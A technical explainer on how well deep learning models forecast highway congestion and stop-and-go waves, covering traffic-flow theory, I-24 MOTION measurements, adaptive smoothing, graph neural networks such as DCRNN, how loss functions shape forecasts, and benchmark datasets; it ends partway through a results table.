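# How reliable are deep learning forecasts of traffic congestion and stop-and-go waves?

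## What are stop-and-go waves, and what must a forecast get right?

A stop-and-go wave is a short band of slow or stopped traffic that moves against the direction of driving as vehicles pass through it. Drivers brake, crawl or halt for a while, and then find open road ahead, often with no crash or roadworks in sight. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) describes the wave as a queue of roughly constant length that moves backwards at 10 to 20 km/h. Some waves in Florida travelled 50 km. It is less certain how common they are. *Data-Driven Traffic Reconstruction and Kernel Methods for Identifying Stop-and-Go Congestion* (Ramirez Sanchez, Raghavan and Wu, 2023) cites an estimate that they could make up 20 percent of traffic jams in the Netherlands, and describes such estimates as rare.

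Road operators want to know about congestion before it arrives so that they can lower speed limits, warn drivers or estimate travel times. Many forecasts now use deep learning, in which neural networks learn from months of road-sensor records and then predict the speed at many points, from a few minutes to about an hour ahead. The average errors of these forecasts look small, but we need some traffic theory to judge whether they stay small when a jam begins or at its moving edge.

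### Flow, density and speed

Flow, q, is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour. Density, k, is the number of vehicles on a kilometre of road at one moment. Speed, v, is how fast those vehicles travel on average, and the three obey

q = k × v

If each kilometre of road has 20 vehicles on it and they all drive at 90 km/h, 1,800 vehicles pass a roadside observer in an hour, the ones that were within 90 km upstream at the start.

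A location's fundamental diagram plots traffic flow against density. On an almost empty road, flow rises in proportion to density because extra vehicles do not slow anyone down. Flow peaks at the road's capacity. Beyond that, each added vehicle slows the others so much that flow falls, reaching zero when traffic stands still. Most researchers draw the curve as a triangle or a parabola (Anupriya, Graham and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways*), though real measurements scatter widely on the congested side. A forecast of flow alone does not show whether there is a jam, because 1,200 vehicles an hour can mean 13 vehicles per kilometre at 90 km/h or 60 per kilometre at 20 km/h.

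A bottleneck is a place that can pass fewer vehicles than the road leading to it, such as an on-ramp, a lost lane, a hill or a crash site. At a merge, a queue forms once the main road and the ramp together bring more traffic than the road beyond can carry. The outflow then falls below the road's capacity of a few minutes earlier, a loss called the capacity drop (*A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop*, 2013). *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 3 to 18 percent across different bottlenecks, and of 5 to 18 percent at a single merge on different occasions. It traces the loss to drivers who hesitate. In drone footage from Nanjing, two vehicles in one platoon began to accelerate about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds late, and each left a gap in front that no one could use.

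Researchers disagree about the size of the drop. Anupriya and colleagues found published estimates from 2 to 25 percent, and a study by the economists Anderson and Davis that found no evidence of a drop. The Anupriya team's own analysis of three Californian bottlenecks suggests that ordinary curve-fitting can severely bias the estimate. A forecaster should therefore treat the capacity of a congested bottleneck as varying by site and by day.

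### How fast a congestion front moves

Traffic engineers plot jams on a time-space diagram, with time on the horizontal axis and position on the vertical axis, increasing in the direction of travel. Each vehicle appears as a line that rises steeply when the vehicle is fast and runs flat when it has stopped. Colour usually marks speed. A stop-and-go wave appears as a narrow slow stripe that slants down to the right, because the slow patch moves upstream over time. A horizontal cut through the diagram gives the record of one fixed sensor, and a vertical cut gives the state of the whole road at one moment. A forecast estimates the part of the diagram to the right of the present.

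The edge of a slow region is a congestion front, the boundary between free-flowing and congested traffic. Its speed follows from the fact that vehicles do not vanish. Imagine an observer who moves with the front at speed w, counted as positive in the driving direction. Upstream traffic has flow q1 and density k1, and it reaches the observer at the rate q1 − w·k1, which is the flow past a fixed point minus the vehicles that the observer's own movement avoids. On the downstream side vehicles leave at the rate q2 − w·k2. The front has no length and cannot store vehicles, so the two rates are equal, and rearranging gives

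w = (q2 − q1) / (k2 − k1)

In one lane, for example, traffic arriving at 1,800 vehicles an hour and 90 km/h has a density of 20 vehicles per kilometre. It meets a queue moving at 20 km/h with 60 vehicles per kilometre, a flow of 1,200 vehicles an hour. The front between them moves at w = (1,200 − 1,800) / (60 − 20) = −15 km/h, where the minus sign means upstream. Counting vehicles gives the same speed. In four minutes, 120 vehicles arrive and 80 get through, and the 40 extra are just enough to raise one kilometre of road from 20 vehicles to 60.

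The front's speed depends heavily on how much traffic arrives. If only 1,500 vehicles an hour arrive, still at 90 km/h, the same front moves back at about 7 km/h, covering 3.5 km in half an hour instead of 7.5 km. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, the queue shrinks from behind at about 4 km/h. Forecasting where a queue will end therefore depends largely on forecasting how much traffic will reach it.

The speed of a moving jam's downstream edge depends instead on how drivers pull away. If stopped cars are 7.5 metres apart, measured from front bumper to front bumper, and each driver starts 1.8 seconds after the one in front, the edge moves back 7.5 metres every 1.8 seconds. That is again 15 km/h, whatever the demand. This is why waves on very different roads travel at similar speeds.

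### Queues, moving jams and trains of waves

The most common form of congestion is a queue at a bottleneck. In *Empirical Features of Congested Traffic States and Their Implications for Traffic Modeling*, a study of some 245 breakdowns on 30 km of the German A5 near Frankfurt, Schönhof and Helbing explain that such a queue can stretch for kilometres and last for hours, but its downstream end stays at the bottleneck. In the formula, flow is the same on both sides of that end, so w is zero there and only the upstream end moves.

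Both ends of a wide moving jam travel upstream. Vehicles inside it are nearly at a standstill, and the jam can pass ramps and motorway junctions without changing speed. Less traffic flows out of it than out of a standing queue, and Han and colleagues attribute this difference to how drivers' delays interact.

A train of stop-and-go waves is a series of such moving jams. Helbing, Treiber and colleagues (2009), in *Theoretical vs. Empirical Classification and Prediction of Congested Traffic States*, reserve the name for cases where traffic flows freely between the jams, and use "oscillating congested traffic" for cases where it stays slow throughout. Many other authors use one name for both. *Transforming Police-Car Swerving for Mitigating Isolated Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (He, 2026) makes a distinction that is more useful to a forecaster, between an isolated wave with dense but free-flowing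 traffic on either side and the periodic waves that a fixed bottleneck keeps producing. When a bottleneck produces waves for two hours, a forecaster can expect the next one, though its exact timing may be hard to predict. An upstream sensor can't detect an isolated wave until it arrives, so only sensors further down the road can detect it in advance.

### What the cameras near Nashville recorded

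The most detailed measurements come from I-24 MOTION, a stretch of interstate southeast of Nashville, Tennessee. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, in which 276 cameras on 40 tall poles cover 4.2 miles (6.75 km) almost without a gap, and software turns the video into trajectory data, the positions of individual vehicles over time. About 150,000 vehicles use the road each day, and rush hour regularly brings stop-and-go traffic.

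Gloudemans and colleagues measured the waves upstream of three incidents in November 2022. The spacing between waves is their speed multiplied by their period, the time between one slowdown and the next at a fixed point.

| Incident | Wave speed (mph) | Period (min) | Range of speeds (mph) | Spacing (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rear-end crash | 12.6 | 2.1 | 0–14.8 | 0.44 |
| Debris in a lane | 12.5 | 5.0 | 8.4–42.5 | 1.04 |
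| Sideswipe crash | 13.1 | 1.8 | 8.7–19.5 | 0.39 |

The periods vary almost threefold, even though the speeds barely differ. These values are approximate, as the waves never repeat exactly, and the same cameras also recorded ripples only about 30 seconds apart. Schönhof and Helbing summarise older work on wide jams, which gives much longer periods of 4 to 20 minutes and spacings of 2.5 to 5 km. Some of this difference may arise because sparse sensors miss short waves.

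Three incidents are a small sample. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues; preprint 2024, journal version January 2026) used a program to detect waves in six mornings of traffic. The program marks each point where a vehicle's speed falls below a chosen threshold or climbs back above it, then links neighbouring points across vehicles to form a connected shape for each wave. With a threshold of 15 mph, it found between 36 and 105 waves per morning in the leftmost lane.

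At that threshold, the upstream edges, where drivers brake, moved at 11.7 to 12.8 mph on average, depending on the lane. The downstream edges, where drivers accelerate, moved at 11.1 to 11.7 mph. The upstream edge was faster in every lane, so the waves widened as they travelled. These averages leave out edges that covered less than half a mile, whose speeds were close to random.

Most of the waves also moved at a steady speed. A straight line fitted the path of the braking edge well (R² above 0.9) in 98.5 percent of cases in the leftmost lane and 84.9 percent in the rightmost, where ramps may disturb the waves. With a speed threshold of 40 mph, the shares fell to 44.1 and 28.1 percent, so the slow core of a wave moves much more regularly than the milder slowing around it. Many waves also merged or split. These results come from one road in one season, and the wave speeds of 18 to 21 km/h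 are at the top of the worldwide range given by He and colleagues, so a speed measured in Tennessee may not suit a road elsewhere.

Stop-and-go waves change a driver's speed abruptly. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION*, computed trips from the speeds measured on one morning. On one trip, in the leftmost lane, speed fell from 60 mph to almost nothing within 40 seconds, while the other lanes slowed less. The full stretch of road took about 4 minutes in free flow, and during the rush, leaving ten minutes earlier or later could change the trip by up to 4 minutes. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, give an example of a vehicle that met eight stop-and-go cycles in 3.93 miles and 772 seconds. It met one about every hundred seconds because it was driving towards the waves. If the waves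 moved at 12.5 mph, one would have passed a fixed sensor about every four minutes, a pattern that five-minute averages largely erase.

### Onset, propagation and dissipation

Forecasting congestion involves three tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

Onset is the change from free flow to congestion at a place. The model has to predict a jam before any sensor has recorded it, although something as small as one lane change in dense traffic may trigger the jam.

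Propagation is the movement of a front or wave that already exists. It is much easier to forecast because waves hold their speed and downstream sensors have already detected them, but the forecast must still be precise. An error of 1 mph in wave speed puts a wave half a mile out of place after 30 minutes, which is more than the spacing between waves behind the rear-end crash in the table. By then the forecast could show moving traffic where vehicles are standing. A wave at 12 mph crosses the camera stretch in 21 minutes, so an hour-ahead forecast for that stretch concerns waves that have not yet entered it or do not yet exist.

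Dissipation is the return to free flow. A queue shrinks only when less traffic arrives than the bottleneck lets out, and the capacity drop reduces that outflow once a queue has formed. If a bottleneck can pass 2,000 vehicles an hour before a queue forms and 1,800 afterwards, a demand of 1,900 would not start a jam but would keep an existing one growing. Events upstream can also reduce the traffic arriving at a jam. Helbing and colleagues show a morning on the A5 when waves from one bottleneck led to an accident further upstream, which reduced the flow enough for the older congestion to dissolve. Ji and colleagues note in *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* that researchers have studied how waves end far less than how they grow.

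### Baselines and error measures

The prediction horizon, h, is how far ahead of the last measurement a forecast looks. Any model should at least beat two simple baselines:

- Persistence assumes that the present speed will continue: forecast(t + h) = v(t). It misses every onset by construction.
- The historical average is the mean of past speeds at the same place, time of day and day of the week. It captures the daily rush hour, but it cannot place an individual wave.

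Three measures summarise the errors. With n forecasts, and e for the difference between forecast and observed speed:

- MAE, the mean absolute error, is (1/n) Σ |e|.
- RMSE, the root mean square error, is √((1/n) Σ e²).
- MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, is (100/n) Σ |e| / v, where v is the observed speed.

MAE weights every km/h of error equally, while RMSE gives large errors extra weight. A forecast that is off by 5 km/h twice and one that is off by 0 and then 10 km/h both have an MAE of 5 km/h, but their RMSEs are 5 and 7.1 km/h. MAPE divides each error by the actual speed, so an error of 5 km/h counts as 5 percent at 100 km/h and 50 percent at 10 km/h. It is undefined when traffic is stationary.

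## What do the networks see, and how do they turn it into a forecast?

Few roads have cameras like those near Nashville, so most forecasting networks learn from loop detectors or roadside radar. Loop detectors are wire coils in the road surface that count vehicles and measure their speed at one point, and radar reports the same quantities. Both usually report averages rather than data on individual vehicles. *Stop-and-go wave super-resolution reconstruction via iterative refinement* (Ji, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual averaging interval as 30 seconds to 5 minutes and the usual spacing as 0.5 to 1 mile. *Data-Model Synchronization in Extended Kalman Filters for Accurate Online Traffic State Estimation* (Schreiter, van Hinsbergen and colleagues, 2010) describes more closely spaced detectors in the Netherlands, about 500 metres apart and reporting every minute.

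Stop-and-go waves can fit between detectors. Behind the rear-end crash near Nashville, the waves were 0.44 miles apart, so two at a time would have fit between detectors spaced a mile apart.

### What averaging does to a wave

Suppose a wave holds traffic at a detector to 15 km/h for 2 minutes of a five-minute interval, and traffic runs at 60 km/h for the other 3. The average over time is

(2 × 15 + 3 × 60) / 5 = 42 km/h

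In the record, the wave looks like slow, steady traffic at 42 km/h, although nobody drove at that speed. If one minute of the wave falls in each of two intervals, both average 51 km/h. The same wave can therefore appear as quite different speeds in the record, depending on when the intervals start.

Many detectors make the wave look milder still, because they average speed over vehicles, and more vehicles pass when traffic moves quickly. If 1,500 vehicles an hour pass at 60 km/h and 900 an hour at 15 km/h, then 75 fast vehicles and 30 slow ones cross the detector in those five minutes, and their mean speed is 47 km/h. But the 105 vehicles would need a total of 3.25 hours to drive one kilometre each at these speeds, an average of 32 km/h. Travel time depends on this lower figure. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Adaptive Smoothing Methods for Freeway Traffic Reconstruction*,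 compared radar sensors with the Nashville cameras and attributed most of the mismatch they found at low speeds to this bias.

Long averages are useful because short ones are noisy. In a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, only ten pass in 30 seconds, so one slow lorry shifts the mean. Treiber, Kesting and Wilson (2009), in *Reconstructing the Traffic State by Fusion of Heterogeneous Data*, note that a wider window reduces this noise but can lose sharp features such as the edges of waves. *Measuring Traffic* (2008) offers a compromise for live use, a running average that weights each new reading by the number of vehicles it is based on. A five-minute reading based on ten vehicles gets a weight of only one sixth.

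Researchers often test forecasting networks on two Californian datasets of speeds averaged over five minutes. METR-LA covers 207 loop detectors on highways in Los Angeles County from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY covers 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area from January to May 2017. METR-LA has 6.5 million readings, out of the about 7.3 million it would have if no detector had ever failed.

Speed alone is also a poor indicator of how close a road is to its capacity. On a triangular fundamental diagram, vehicles drive at 90 km/h whether 1,000 or 1,800 of them pass in an hour. A network that receives only speeds then gets the same input from a road well below capacity as from one where traffic is about to break down. Real speeds do fall slightly as traffic gets denser, and many models also take the time of day as an input, which approximates demand fairly well on an ordinary day.

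### Filling the gaps between detectors

To draw a full time-space diagram from scattered detectors, an analyst has to estimate the speeds between them. A common tool for this is the adaptive smoothing method, which Treiber and Helbing introduced in 2002 in *An adaptive smoothing method for traffic state identification from incomplete information*. It relies on two regularities: disturbances in free traffic move downstream at somewhat less than the speed drivers choose on an empty road, and disturbances in congested traffic move upstream at about 15 km/h.

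The method computes two weighted averages of the detector readings, one as if traffic were congested and one as if it were free. For the speed at place x and time t, a reading from place xᵢ and time tᵢ gets the weight

exp( −|x − xᵢ| / σ − |t − tᵢ − (x − xᵢ) / c| / τ )

Here c is the speed of disturbances, −15 km/h for the congested average and about +70 km/h for the free one. The constants σ and τ control how fast the weight fades with distance and time, and Treiber, Kesting and Wilson set them to half the detector spacing and half the reporting interval. The final estimate blends the two averages:

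V = a × V(congested) + (1 − a) × V(free), with a = ½ [1 + tanh((60 − V*) / 20)]

V* is the lower of the two averages, in km/h. When V* is 20 km/h, the congested average gets 98 percent of the weight, and at 100 km/h it gets 2 percent.

The tilt in the weights lets the method connect a slowdown at one detector with the same slowdown at the next. On the M42 near Birmingham, where detectors stand about 100 metres apart, Treiber and colleagues withheld the readings from most of the detectors and estimated them from the rest. With a detector every 2.5 km, the method did about as well as ordinary smoothing did with one every kilometre.

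It also uses measurements taken after the moment it estimates. If a congested point lies halfway between two detectors 2 km apart, the estimate for 8:00 relies most on the downstream detector's reading from 7:56 and the upstream detector's reading from 8:04, because a disturbance moving upstream at 15 km/h takes 4 minutes to travel 1 km. This is sensible for a historical map, and *Predicting Stochastic Travel Times based on High-Volume Floating Car Data* (2018) recommends such methods for offline analysis.

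Smoothing can leak later data into a forecasting test. If a researcher smooths the whole record before splitting it into past and future, the inputs for a forecast made at 8:00 already contain traces of the traffic at 8:04. Those four minutes cover most of a five-minute forecast, but they matter much less for a forecast an hour ahead. With detectors 483 metres apart, as on the Nashville corridor, the leak is about one minute. Researchers can prevent it by leaving out every reading later than the forecast time when they smooth the inputs, and a study that feeds smoothed speeds to a network should state that it left those readings out.

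Treiber and colleagues call the method unsuited to live use "in its present form". When they extended it into the near future, it forecast stop-and-go waves very well but wrongly moved the fixed end of a bottleneck queue upstream at 15 km/h. Rempe, Franeck and colleagues (2016), in *Online freeway traffic estimation with real floating car data*, later adapted it to make live estimates from speeds that vehicles report, and had to deal with sparse and late data. The 2026 version by Ji and colleagues processes four hours of data from 27 km of road in about a second, which is fast enough for a control room, but it still weights data from both before and after each moment it estimates. Control rooms commonly use a simpler method, filling each gap with the most recent reading.

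Smoothing can't restore what the detectors never reported. Ji and colleagues tuned the method on one morning of Nashville data, with radar readings every 30 seconds, and checked the result against the cameras. Based on their figures for the leftmost lane, the smoothed map missed 12 percent of the time-space area where traffic moved below 48 km/h, 41 percent of the area below 24 km/h and 79 percent of the area below 16 km/h. These sensors are closer together and report more often than most. A network trained to predict such a map learns to leave out much of the near-standstill traffic, and a test against the same map would not reveal the omission.

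### One network, step by step

The diffusion convolutional recurrent neural network (DCRNN) is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, in this case road sensors. Li, Yu and colleagues introduced it for the two Californian datasets in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (2017). It is old for a machine learning model, but many later models change only one or two of its parts.

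The map comes first. For each pair of sensors, Li and colleagues took the driving distance d from sensor i to sensor j and set a weight

W(i, j) = exp(−d² / s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the distances, with a weight of zero beyond a cut-off. If s were 2 km, a sensor 1 km down the road would get a weight of 0.78, one at 2 km 0.37 and one at 4 km 0.02. Driving distance gives the graph a direction, because a driver can reach the next sensor in a minute but may need a long detour to get back. It also keeps the two carriageways of a motorway apart, which lie metres from each other and can have entirely different traffic.

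Next, each sensor's reading has to mix with those of its neighbours. The operation for this is the diffusion convolution:

Y = Σ (aₘ Fᵐ + bₘ Gᵐ) X, summed over m = 0, 1, …, K − 1

X holds the readings, with one row for each sensor. F is the table W with every row divided by its sum, so multiplying X by F replaces each reading with a weighted average of readings downstream. G is made the same way after swapping W's rows and columns, and it averages readings upstream. The power m repeats the averaging m times, and training finds the coefficients aₘ and bₘ. The name comes from a random walk, because Fᵐ contains the probabilities of where someone hopping randomly from sensor to sensor would be after m hops.

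Picture three sensors A, B and C in driving order, with speeds of 90, 90 and 20 km/h. For simplicity, each has a link only to the next one along and none to itself. One step of F brings B's 90 to A, and two steps bring C's 20. With K = 3, the result at A is

(a₀ + b₀) × 90 + a₁ × 90 + a₂ × 20

The remaining upstream terms are zero because A has no neighbour behind it. If training has made a₂ positive, the jam at C lowers A's value while A and B still read 90, so the network can detect a wave before it reaches A. The upstream terms likewise let the network detect traffic heading for a queue before that traffic arrives.

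Li and colleagues tested what each direction of exchange between sensors contributes. Error on held-out data was much higher with no exchange, and it was lower with exchange in both directions than in one. They also built a variant with a symmetric graph, which gives a jam ahead and a jam behind the same weight. On METR-LA, the variant's mean absolute error was nearly the same as the original model's for forecasts 15 minutes ahead (2.80 mph against 2.77), but clearly higher for forecasts an hour ahead (3.81 mph against 3.60).

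DCRNN also needs a memory of how traffic has developed. It uses a gated recurrent unit, a standard network component that updates a stored state H with each new reading, but it replaces the usual matrix multiplications with diffusion convolutions. Writing ★ for that convolution and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, one update goes as follows:

- r = sigmoid(Θ₁ ★ [X(t), H(t−1)] + β₁), a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old state enters the proposed new one.
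- u = sigmoid(Θ₂ ★ [X(t), H(t−1)] + β₂), also between 0 and 1, the share of the old state to keep.
- C = tanh(Θ₃ ★ [X(t), r ⊙ H(t−1)] + β₃), the proposed new state.
- H(t) = u ⊙ H(t−1) + (1 − u) ⊙ C, the state that results.

Training finds the filters Θ and the constants β. When u is 0.9, the sensor keeps 90 percent of its old state, so a new reading changes it little. At 0.1, the old state is mostly replaced, as it should be when a queue arrives. Each sensor has 64 values of u in each of two layers.

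Two copies of this machinery, an encoder and a decoder, produce the forecast. The encoder reads the recent past, usually the last hour in twelve five-minute steps, and passes its final state to the decoder, which produces the next hour one step at a time. *Transfer Learning with Graph Neural Networks for Short-Term Highway Traffic Forecasting* (2020) notes that this state has a fixed length, so everything the decoder gets from the past hour has to fit into it.

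The decoder takes its own last forecast as input for the next one, so an early mistake can grow. If it received the true speeds at every step of training, it would not learn to recover from its own errors. Li and colleagues therefore start with the true speeds and gradually replace them with the decoder's own forecasts. The chance of receiving the true speeds at training iteration i is 3,000 / (3,000 + exp(i / 3,000)), which is nearly 1 at first and falls to one half after about 24,000 iterations. This helped most at long prediction horizons. A version that received only its own forecasts from the start did much worse.

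### Temporal convolution and attention

Recurrent models process readings one time step at a time. STGCN, which Yu, Yin and Zhu published in 2017, instead slides short filters along each sensor's record. Such a filter can respond to a pattern like "falling for three readings", and the network can process all time steps in parallel, which makes training faster. STGCN passes information between sensors through an undirected graph. Li and colleagues regard this as a limitation, since traffic depends more on what happens downstream than upstream.

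Graph WaveNet, from 2019, keeps the diffusion convolution but differs from DCRNN in three ways. Its time filters skip readings, so a few layers cover a long history. Eight layers, with gaps that alternate between one and two readings, span 13 readings, or a little over an hour. Besides the table of weights from the map, it learns a second one from the data, so two sensors can influence each other even if they are far apart by road. It also produces all twelve future steps at once instead of feeding each forecast into the next.

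In all these models, the weights between sensors stay the same after training, but on a real road they ought to change. One place may affect another strongly at some times and hardly at all at others, which *Deep Learning on Traffic Prediction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists among the main difficulties of the field. A sensor 2 km downstream has little bearing on forecasts of free-flowing traffic, but it may be the most useful sensor on the road if it has just recorded a jam.

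Attention computes the weights afresh from the current readings. The network gives each pair of sensors a score and turns the scores into shares:

share(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, n)), summed over all sensors n

Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become shares of 79, 11 and 11 percent. ASTGCN, from 2019, uses such shares to strengthen or weaken the links of an ordinary road graph, and weights the links between time steps in a similar way. It also takes in data from the same hours of the previous day and week. STAEformer, from 2023, replaces the road graph with a set of numbers learned for each sensor and time step, and uses attention to let every sensor draw on every other. Comparisons with much simpler models on the same data are needed to judge whether such elaborate spatial parts justify their added complexity.

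### How far ahead of a wave the network can look

A forecast for one sensor can use only information that the network has passed to that sensor. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, states as a general rule that after k rounds of exchange, a point holds information from up to k hops away. This distance determines how far in advance the network can forecast an approaching wave.

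If detectors are 0.8 km apart, links join only neighbours, and two graph layers each reach two hops, the network can use data from up to four hops, or 3.2 km, away. A wave moving upstream at 15 km/h covers that distance in about 13 minutes. A wave due in half an hour is 7.5 km away, out of the network's range, and one due in an hour is 15 km away, which would take 19 hops to reach. Beyond 13 minutes, the network can predict only from what usually happens at that place and time.

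A queue's growth depends on how much traffic arrives, and that traffic comes from much further away. In free traffic at 90 km/h, the vehicles that will join a queue in half an hour are now 45 km upstream, and many are on other roads or have not set off. Four hops upstream cover only about two minutes of driving. This is a serious gap, and adding layers would not close it where there are no sensors further upstream.

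In real graphs, a hop can reach further than in this example. Li and colleagues link each sensor to all others within the cut-off, so a single hop may cover several kilometres, though with a small weight. DCRNN also exchanges information between sensors at every five-minute update, in both the encoder and the decoder. A wave at 15 km/h moves 1.25 km in that time, which two hops of 0.8 km are enough to cover. So DCRNN can in principle carry a wave along the road for the full hour. However, each exchange averages over several sensors, and repeated averaging tends to blur a sharp edge.

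Extending a network's reach can make its forecasts worse. When Li and colleagues widened the filter by increasing K, the error fell quickly at first and then rose slightly, because a wider filter has more coefficients to learn. Deep graph networks also suffer from over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all points look alike, and over-squashing, in which too much distant information has to fit into too few numbers. Bahi lists both among the constraints that determine whether anyone adopts these models. Attention between all sensors avoids the hop limit, but the network still has to learn which of several hundred sensors matter at a given moment, and it has few examples of severe jams to learn from.

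### What training rewards

Training adjusts the coefficients to make one number, the loss, as small as possible over the training months. For forecasts that give a single speed, the loss is usually the mean squared error or the mean absolute error. Li and colleagues used absolute error to train the neural networks they compared with DCRNN. They describe DCRNN's training as maximising the likelihood of the observed speeds. This is equivalent to minimising squared error if the errors follow a normal distribution, or absolute error if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

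The two losses give very different forecasts when traffic could either flow freely or become congested. For example, given everything the sensors report, traffic at one location might have a 60 percent chance of running at 90 km/h in half an hour and a 40 percent chance of crawling at 20 km/h.

| Forecast (km/h) | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,940 | 42.0 |
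| 62 | 1,176 | 33.6 |
| 90 | 1,960 | 28.0 |

Squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62 km/h, a speed that hardly ever occurs there. Absolute error is smallest at the median, which is 90 km/h. Raising a forecast that lies between the two speeds by 1 km/h brings it closer to the truth in 60 percent of cases and further away in 40 percent, so the average absolute error keeps falling until the forecast reaches 90.

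The best forecast under absolute error is 90 km/h when the probability of a jam is below one half and 20 km/h when it is above. A model with this loss therefore gives the same output for a 5 percent risk as for a 45 percent risk, although an operator might want to act on the higher risk. Real speeds scatter around both values, which makes the change from one forecast to the other a little less abrupt.

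A forecast trained on squared error does fall as the risk of a jam grows. If the probability of a jam is p, the forecast is 90 − 70p km/h, which gives 86.5 km/h at 5 percent and 58.5 km/h at 45 percent. But a reader can't tell whether 58.5 km/h means that there might be a jam or that traffic will certainly be moderately slow. A warning sign that switches on when the forecast drops below 50 km/h would also stay off until p passes 57 percent, which is later than with a forecast trained on absolute error.

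Li, Knoop and van Lint (2024) found in *How predictable are macroscopic traffic states* that forecast speeds on real motorways can split into a congested and a free-flowing case. A model can output the whole distribution of speeds instead of one speed. Alternatively, training can give more weight to errors in slow traffic, so that the forecast switches to congestion at a lower probability of congestion.

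The same arithmetic applies to waves because their timing is uncertain. Suppose a bottleneck sends out a wave every five minutes, and each wave slows traffic to 15 km/h for two minutes, followed by three minutes at 60 km/h. Half an hour ahead, the input data may give a network good evidence that the waves will continue but none about the minute in which each will arrive. The chance of slow traffic in any given minute is 40 percent. Training on squared error therefore leads to a flat forecast of 42 km/h, and training on absolute error leads to a flat forecast of 60 km/h, even if the detectors report every second.

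Li and colleagues saw something similar in their hour-ahead forecasts. DCRNN predicted the start and end of the rush hour better than a recurrent network without a graph, but it smoothed over small oscillations in the measured speed. They took this as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable if the oscillations are noise. But if the oscillations are what remains of stop-and-go waves after five-minute averaging, the forecast leaves out the waves entirely.

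## What do small average errors say about congested traffic?

A forecast can leave out stop-and-go waves and still have a small average error, because traffic on most roads flows freely most of the time. The average also depends on which roads and months a researcher tests on, and traffic researchers have used the same few Californian datasets for years. Velikonivtsev, Alimaskina and colleagues (2025) note in *Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling* that most work on traffic forecasting with graph neural networks uses only METR-LA, PEMS-BAY or closely related datasets.

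### What the benchmark datasets contain

The related datasets come from PeMS, the California transport department's archive, which collects readings from more than 45,000 detectors every 30 seconds and combines them into five-minute values. *An Empirical Experiment on Deep Learning Models for Predicting Traffic Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) lists where and when each dataset was collected.

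| Dataset | Quantity to forecast | Sensors | Period | Five-minute steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | speed | 207 | March–June 2012 | 34,272 |
| PEMS-BAY | speed | 325 | January–June 2017 | 52,116 |
| PEMS03 | flow | 358 | September–November 2018 | 26,208 |
| PEMS04 | flow | 307 | January–February 2018 | 16,992 |
| PEMS07 | flow | 883 | May–August 2017 | 28,224 |
| PEMS08 | flow | 170 | July–August 2016 | 17,856 |

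Some descriptions of PEMS-BAY have it end in May 2017, but its 52,116 steps fill 181 days, which run to the end of June.

In the usual test, a model takes twelve five-minute steps of traffic data and forecasts the next twelve. It trains on the earliest 60 or 70 percent of the record and is tested on the last fifth. For PEMS08 that fifth is about twelve days in August 2016, so any test results for severe jams come from those days alone.

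Four of the six datasets test forecasts of flow, but even with a perfect flow forecast, you can't always tell whether the road will be clear or queued.

METR-LA and PEMS-BAY avoid that problem, but their data come from sparse highway sensors, and their graphs reflect distances between sensors instead of road connections. Velikonivtsev and colleagues have released an alternative that covers every road segment in two large cities, with almost 100,000 segments in the larger one. It contains speeds and volumes derived from vehicles' GPS signals between July and November 2024. In these cities, delays on distant roads are more strongly correlated during rush hour than at other times. Averaging errors over the whole day can therefore obscure how a model performs in the hours when information from other roads is likely to matter most.

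How much of the data counts as free flow depends on how congestion is defined. *Short-Term Traffic Congestion Prediction Using Machine Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper by Theodoropoulos, Nikolarakis and Theodoridis, puts congestion at typically less than 15 percent of observations. It counts a sensor as congested when the measured speed drops below 65 percent of that sensor's 90th percentile, the speed exceeded only a tenth of the time. If that percentile is 68 mph, congestion starts below 44 mph.

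Such a small share makes it easy for a ranking to go wrong. With 85 percent of readings in free flow, a model that is off by 1.5 mph there and by 8 mph in congestion has a mean absolute error of

0.85 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 8 = 2.48 mph

A competing model with an error of 1.2 mph in free flow and 9.4 mph in congestion would have an average error of 2.43 mph. It would rank higher, although it is clearly worse in congestion.

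### How far the clock and a sensor's own past go

In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) tested how much graph networks improve on much simpler forecasts. Their simplest traffic model, AR(12), forecasts each sensor's next hour from a weighted sum of only that sensor's last twelve readings, with separate weights for each prediction horizon. A better version also uses the time of day, encoded as sine and cosine curves that repeat daily.

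They ran these models and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, themselves. For comparison they took published results from BasicTS+, a 2024 benchmark by Shao and colleagues, and followed its format of twelve steps in and twelve out. A selection of the errors, averaged over all twelve forecast steps, looks like this:

| Model | Exchange between sensors | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PEMS08 (vehicles per 5 min) |
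|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(12) | no | 4.10 | 2.25 | 22.4 |
| AR(12) with time of day | no | 3.75 | 2.07 | 17.9 |
| LSTM | no | 3.38 | 1.73 | 16.9 |
| STID | no | 3.12 | 1.56 | 14.2 |
| DCRNN | yes | 3.03 | 1.59 | 15.2 |
| Graph WaveNet | yes | 3.03 | 1.59 | 14.7 |
| D²STGNN | yes | 2.88 | 1.52 | 14.1 |

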